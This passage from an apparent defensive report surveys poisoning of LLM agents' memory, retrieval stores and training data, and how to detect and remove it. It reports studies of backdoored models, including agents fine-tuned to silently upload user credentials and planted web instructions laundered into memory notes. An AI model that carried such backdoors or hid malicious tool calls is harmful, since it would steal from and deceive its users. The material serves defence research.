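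*Utility Under Attack* (2026) measured the harm from false statements alone by planting plainly worded falsehoods, with no instructions or optimisation, in an agent's memory. When these made up 1.2% of the stored text, they removed two-thirds of the memory's value to the agent. A filter that had caught 83.2% of indirect injections in another test let all 360 false memories through. A false refund policy can be worded exactly like a true one, and the study attributes the filter's misses to the limits of judging content alone rather than to a fault in that filter.

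### Choosing what may enter a store

Since false content can look normal, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends placing controls where an agent writes to memory. The agent should treat a web page or a ticket differently from the user's own words, record the source of each note and keep trusted and untrusted material separate in summaries.

*MemSentry* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule and quarantines anything from an unverified outside source, whatever its content. Even notes from inside the company must come from someone with the right permissions, pose little risk and belong to an approved category. This would stop the false refund note, but it would also hold back a customer's new phone number until somebody verified it.

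*MemPoison* (2026) compares each defence with a baseline that rejects every new memory, which prevents all poisoning but makes the memory useless. It tunes its adjustable defences to a target of keeping 85% of legitimate memories, so even a well-tuned defence may discard about one in seven.

A company could instead store everything and rank untrusted notes lower when it retrieves them. One simple method adds a bonus for trust to each note's score:

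$$\text{score}(m) = s(m) + w \cdot t(m)$$

Here s is the note's similarity to the question, t is 1 for a trusted source and 0 for an untrusted one, and w sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the notes relevant to a question have similarities between 0.80 and 0.95, and an attacker writes one that reaches 0.95. Then w must be more than 0.15 for every trusted note to outrank the attacker's. But with that bonus, every trusted note also outranks every honest customer's note, so in practice the bonus works as a ban on untrusted notes. *Utility Under Attack* describes the same problem, and the bonus it tested worked no better than no defence.

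*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports better results from applying the minimum rule to memory. A note's trust level can't exceed that of its source, however convincing the note sounds, and this cap still applies after another model has summarised it. When the researchers judged trust from content alone, a confident-sounding injection received a high score.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, found that only a handful of 2026 systems enforce such rules when they write to memory, while the rest assume the rules hold. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes defences that act later, when the agent retrieves a memory or just before the memory affects a decision. Some designs combine defences at several stages.

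### Delay and human approval

Quarantine before training means holding new logs for a few weeks before adding them to a dataset. During that time, customers may complain about bad answers, staff may correct them, and the company may learn of an attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest waiting for Wikipedia's moderators for the same reason. The drawback is older training data, which matters to a company like Airbnb that updates its models every few weeks. OWASP recommends limiting a model's exposure to unverified data and looking for anomalies, but gives no measurements of how well either works.

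The company could also have a person approve each memory or training example. OpenAI tested a related policy that tells agents to ask the user before consequential actions such as purchases. OpenAI reports that in simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. The test concerned the agents' own mistakes, not injections or stored data.

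Approval helps only if the reviewer can see the problem. The developer in the MemoryTrap case and most of Wu's raters did not see it. A reviewer who sees only a polite reply about a refund will probably approve it. Showing the original ticket and the refund policy beside the reply would make the review more useful but slower. *memorywire* (2026) therefore reserves human review for the hardest cases, such as a note that mixes a true fact with a planted instruction.

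### Limiting one person's influence

If each member of the travel company's staff has a separate assistant memory, a false note from one ticket affects only the person who handled it. Separation doesn't stop the assistant from saving the note, as Rehberger showed by planting instructions in an individual ChatGPT account. The company also loses the benefit of assistants that learn from one another's cases.

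Feedback limits work similarly for ratings. If the company accepts at most c ratings from each account and trains on a random share p of them, an attacker who needs n ratings in the training set must control about

$$A = \frac{n}{p \cdot c}$$

accounts. With 100 ratings needed, 1% of ratings used and a limit of 20 per account, that is 500 accounts. Without a limit, one account could submit all 10,000. The 100 comes from Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news, but the rest is arithmetic and doesn't measure how a limit performs in practice. An attacker who can create accounts automatically would weaken the protection, and a low limit also reduces the influence of honest users who give a lot of feedback.

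Chen and colleagues set a comparable limit for skills by requiring a new pattern to come from at least three users. They checked this rule on only one legitimate example, so how much it hinders ordinary learning remains unclear.

The strictest control on training data is to exclude every trajectory in which the agent read untrusted content. This rule would have kept the contaminated trajectories in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment out of the dataset, although they tested guardrail models instead. For a web agent, it would also remove nearly all trajectories, including the examples of resistance that *CoDeL* trains on. A more practical rule might exclude a trajectory only if the agent read an outsider's text and then did something sensitive, such as issuing a refund. That rule would miss trajectories in which the agent copied a false statement but did nothing sensitive.

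### Should customer text go in a vector database?

OWASP advises keeping user-supplied information in a vector database instead of retraining a model on it. This suits facts that may need correcting, such as the refund date in a ticket.

The advice makes planted text easier to remove, but it leaves the retrieval route open and in some ways makes an attack easier. A single false ticket among thousands of training examples will usually have little effect, but in a retrieval store it can determine an answer if it is the closest match to a question. Fine-tuning also lets the company test the new model before customers use it.

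The database also only delays the problem if the company later trains on answers based on a false ticket. The company would do better to keep customers' tickets in a separate index from its policies, tell the model which is which, and review any answer based on tickets before using it for training. These precautions reduce the risk that the model mistakes a ticket for a policy, but it may still treat a false ticket as true or follow an instruction in it.

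### Controls for each route

The table lists the controls that seem most useful against each route. "Reasoned" means the case for a control is based on how an attack works, rather than on measurements of that control.

| Route | Control | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web text enters pretraining | Rewriting pages before training | Tested: rewriting removed about 99% of planted gibberish | About 65% of planted product claims survived |
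| An injected teacher writes training examples | Resistant teacher and input filter | Tested on agents' actions | Rare successes can add up in a large dataset |
| The same route | Excluding trajectories that touched untrusted text | Reasoned | Leaves a web agent with almost no data |
| Users submit dishonest ratings | Limit on each account's feedback | Reasoned | An attacker with many accounts |
| Text sways an AI judge | Several different judges | Tested: attack success fell to 10–19% | A fault in the judges' shared rubric |
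| The model retrieves a planted document | Removing instructions from outside text | Tested on simulated agent tasks | False statements contain no instruction |
| An agent saves a false memory | Trust capped by source | Tested in research systems | Useful outside facts also lose trust |
| An agent learns a bad skill | Agreement between at least three users | Tested on 25 attacks | Several convincing accounts |
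| An injected agent changes the pipeline | Few permissions, with the plan kept apart from outside data | Tested on simulated banking tasks, not model pipelines | Fewer completed tasks, and wrong reviews that need no special permission |

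## How can contaminated data be found and removed?

Some planted content will get past the controls in any data store that outsiders can reach. The company then has to find it, remove it and repair whatever it has affected. In a large dataset, planted items are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 training records, 250 of them planted. Its detector catches 70% of planted records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table compares these records with a fine-tuning set of 5,000 records, also with 250 planted. All the figures are invented.

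| | Large corpus | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Planted records found | 175 | 175 |
| Planted records missed | 75 | 75 |
| Clean records flagged | about 10,000 | about 48 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 1.7% | 79% |

The company could have someone read all 220 or so alerts from the fine-tuning set. A reviewer working through the corpus would read about 58 alerts for every planted record. For half of the corpus alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in about 5,700 clean records.

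The company could instead delete everything the detector flags in the corpus, which would also remove only 1% of its clean data. That loss is often acceptable for web text. Deletion is a worse idea if the false alarms are mostly one kind of record that the model needs, such as customer-service conversations that contain addresses.

The 75 missed records might be too few to do harm, since Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. But an attacker who expected this detector could plant about 830 records and still have 250 left. The example also assumes that misses are independent, but planted records often resemble one another, so a real detector may catch nearly all of them or hardly any.

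### Scanning text and looking for outliers

Text scanners look for suspicious wording. Draganov and colleagues tested two on a standard poisoned dataset in which the planted examples all contained the same odd word. One scanner compared word frequencies with those in an ordinary dataset, and the other was an LLM judge. Both caught every planted example without having a description of the attack. The word-frequency scanner wrongly flagged 0% of the clean examples, and the LLM judge wrongly flagged 6%.

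On the researchers' own hidden-preference data, the word-frequency filter caught only 4% to 5% of the planted answers, and the judge caught about 1% or less. A judge given the target and method of attack caught no more than 5.8%. The judge without this information had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so its flags were not evidence of poisoning. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers had already used a similar judge to discard suspicious answers when they made the data, which a careful attacker could also do.

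Outlier detectors flag records that differ from most of the others, so people can use them without knowing anything about the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a mathematics dataset with 100 planted examples and 5,040 benign ones. Most of the filters, including an LLM judge, found none of the planted examples. The best outlier detector missed more than half and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of planted examples found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

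A company could have tolerated some false alarms in a set this small. The filters failed because the planted examples looked like ordinary training examples on the same subject.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

If a company has already seen its model misbehave, it can look for the training examples responsible. TracIn, one method for doing this, uses copies of the model saved during training. In simplified form, it gives each training example z the score

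$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla B(q;\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here q is the prompt that produced the bad answer, and B measures how strongly the model favours that answer. The model's weights at saved point t are θ_t, η_t is the size of the training step, and ℓ is the loss on z. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The score is positive when training on z also pushes the model towards the bad answer.

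In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples based on science questions, 500 of them planted to teach a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time. When they removed the 500 examples with the highest scores and retrained, the success rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing exactly the planted examples. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

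This is the best result of any data-level method here, but the researchers started with prompts containing the trigger, the wrong answer it produced and the saved copies of the model. They also removed a tenth of the data when a tenth was planted, whereas an investigator wouldn't know how much to remove.

The choice of B also affected how many planted examples were found. When B measured the model's preference for the wrong answer, about 84% of the 500 top-scoring examples were planted ones, compared with only about 50% when B measured the loss over the whole response. Three other tracing methods left the attack success rate close to its original level.

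Tracing is harder when many examples each contribute a little to the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports no change in a model's sycophancy after removing the 60,000 preference examples that a different tracing method had linked to it. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples identified by the same method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

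### Testing a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that created the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out remembered training examples.
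2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs, since one may contain the trigger.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output.
4. It flags the model if one of the best candidates changes its answers sharply.

One backdoor scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made models produce a fixed phrase, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. The scanner didn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to activate the backdoor.

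Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The tester also has to decide what counts as a sharp change, and the researchers used a different measure for insecure code than for fixed phrases.

The scanner is designed mainly for triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. The backdoored model wrote 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea that backdoored models reveal their planted examples, not the full scanner, but there would have been little for the scanner to find.

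Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method for finding backdoors when the tester can only send prompts to the model. The method feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, which sometimes leads the model to a trigger by chance. Starting from 20 ordinary prompts, it found backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of its alerts were correct. Each starting prompt revealed a backdoor only 19.2% of the time, so a tester needs to try several.

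A test's results can change considerably with the threshold for raising an alert. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding which task an attacker has poisoned in a fine-tuned model. With a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of the 30 models in one clean group, the method identified the right task in 27 poisoned models. Lower thresholds raised that number to as many as 72, but flagged more clean models.

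### Hidden tool calls

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that nobody would notice from an agent's replies. They fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents usually also did the work the user had asked for. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main tests no reply mentioned the upload.

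The researchers compared four ways of detecting it.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample the model at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary prompts, and never with a clean model |
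| Measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights | The original model and the suspect's training recipe | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of a clean model |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model for comparison | No reliable difference |

The benchmarks missed the malicious call because they never included its trigger. The call sometimes appears without the trigger when the model runs at a high temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely tokens more often.

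Checking tool calls is the most practical of these methods for a company that runs somebody else's model. A small classifier first screens every call. On its own, it wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, so the researchers had a language model read the conversation and decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious calls. This reduced the false alarm rate to 1.73% and added about half a second per call on average. An agent making 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still have about 17 wrongly flagged.

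The 100% detection rate comes from a narrow test. Every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation, and the study used only one trigger and one family of models. The monitor could stop the harm, but it wouldn't remove the backdoor or identify the data that caused it.

False alarms can also be far more common in ordinary use than in a security test. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 52% to 58% of harmless sessions in which an assistant had memories to recall. In effect, it flagged any session in which the assistant read a memory and then sent an email, which is normal for an assistant.

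### Inspecting content before a model rewrites it

A detector is most likely to catch planted text while the original wording and source are still available. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, an LLM judge flagged nearly all the poisoned trajectories but a much smaller share of the skills made from them.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem when models save summaries of what they have read to memory. An instruction from a web page can become a note about how the user normally works. In tests based on simulated office, banking and travel tasks, at least 95.8% of the planted content turned into notes that looked like the user's own history or habits. The prompt used to generate these notes didn't include an instruction to keep track of sources.

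Filtering the finished notes was unreliable. In one set of tests, the attack success rate was 93.3% both with and without a prompt-injection filter, because summarising had removed anything that looked like an injection. Xu and colleagues then had the software record each note's source, trust level and change history in fields the model couldn't edit, and check those fields before any risky action. When the records were accurate, these checks blocked every unauthorised high-risk action tested.

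Summaries can also make a doubtful claim sound certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that real memory products turned tentative remarks into confident statements. If a customer writes in a ticket that a refund may have been approved, the travel company's assistant might save a note that the company approved it.

This can also happen in agents without a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that coding agents have to summarise their own context in any long session. A company can add a check where a memory manager chooses what to save, but the software that shortens a session has to process everything in it.

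The travel company should therefore scan each ticket when it arrives and again before a model summarises it. It should also keep the original ticket in restricted storage so that it can rescan it if it later gets a better detector.

### Removing content from each store

| Where the content is | How to remove it | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Delete the document and its chunks, then rebuild the index | Which chunks came from which document |
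| Agent memory and skills | Delete the note or skill and everything made from it | What each note, summary and skill was based on |
| Dataset | Restore an earlier version, or remove the affected items | When each item entered, and from what source |
| Fine-tuned model | Return to a clean checkpoint and retrain | Which dataset version each model was trained on |
| Pretrained model | Retrain from an earlier point, or from the beginning | When training first used the planted text |

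The company should first stop its assistants from using the affected material, or they may copy it into new records, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Deleting a memory properly includes finding the content derived from it. A false refund note, for example, might have been used in a weekly summary, a help article and a skill. The company can keep the summary's other information by rewriting it from the remaining tickets, but it has to know that the summary used the note.

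An agent may also have changed files outside its memory. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that removing a malicious skill is not enough, because the skill may have changed the agent's instruction files or configuration. A new setting can affect everything the agent does, even in tasks that never used the skill.

Restoring an earlier version of a dataset is quick but discards every legitimate item added since. Removing only the affected items keeps more data but depends on a complete record of their sources. Neither method changes a model that has already trained on the contaminated data.

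### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, is clean if the company made it before the model trained on any of the planted content. Suppose the false refund ticket entered the travel company's training log on 3 March, and the company released new models on the first of March, April and May. If each model continues training from the last, the company can return to the March model and repeat the later training without the ticket.

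It also has to check the April and May models' replies, which may repeat the false policy. Some could already be in the next training set. If it used the April model as a teacher, the student model may need retraining too.

Many companies can afford to repeat a small fine-tuning run, but repeating pretraining costs far more. A company that downloaded its base model from another developer may have neither the pretraining data nor an earlier checkpoint.

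The information needed to trace contaminated data is often split between separate systems. *Traceprop* (2026) notes that pipeline tools such as MLflow and DVC track data and the steps that processed it, but don't estimate which examples caused a behaviour. Tools that make these estimates don't connect to the pipeline records. An investigator needs both the records and the estimates, so each training example should have an identifier that leads back to the ticket it came from, the people who could edit that ticket, and every model trained on the example.

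### Can a company repair the model instead?

Further training on clean data is cheaper than retraining from scratch, but how well it works depends on what the attacker planted. Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models. Backdoors with a rare trigger are harder to remove, as Boisvert and colleagues found with their agents.

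Unlearning is meant to change a model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain examples. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the chosen text less likely. *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods the exact set of poisoned examples. Across several attacks and types of model, the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour. A company that had found only some of the examples would have less chance of removing it.

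One reason is that a backdoor is a general behavior the model learned from the examples, and the model can lose its memory of their wording without losing the behavior. Unlearning may not last either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, found that gradient ascent often suppresses information without erasing it, and later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring it back.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that trains a model to behave well even while software disturbs its internal activations. The method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without needing to know the trigger. For now, retraining from a clean checkpoint is the more dependable repair.

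A company that knows the trigger can test whether a repair worked. If the trigger is unknown, normal behaviour after the repair is weak evidence of success, because the model also behaved normally before. The repair can also make a remaining backdoor harder to find. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this happened when Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models against adversarial prompts.
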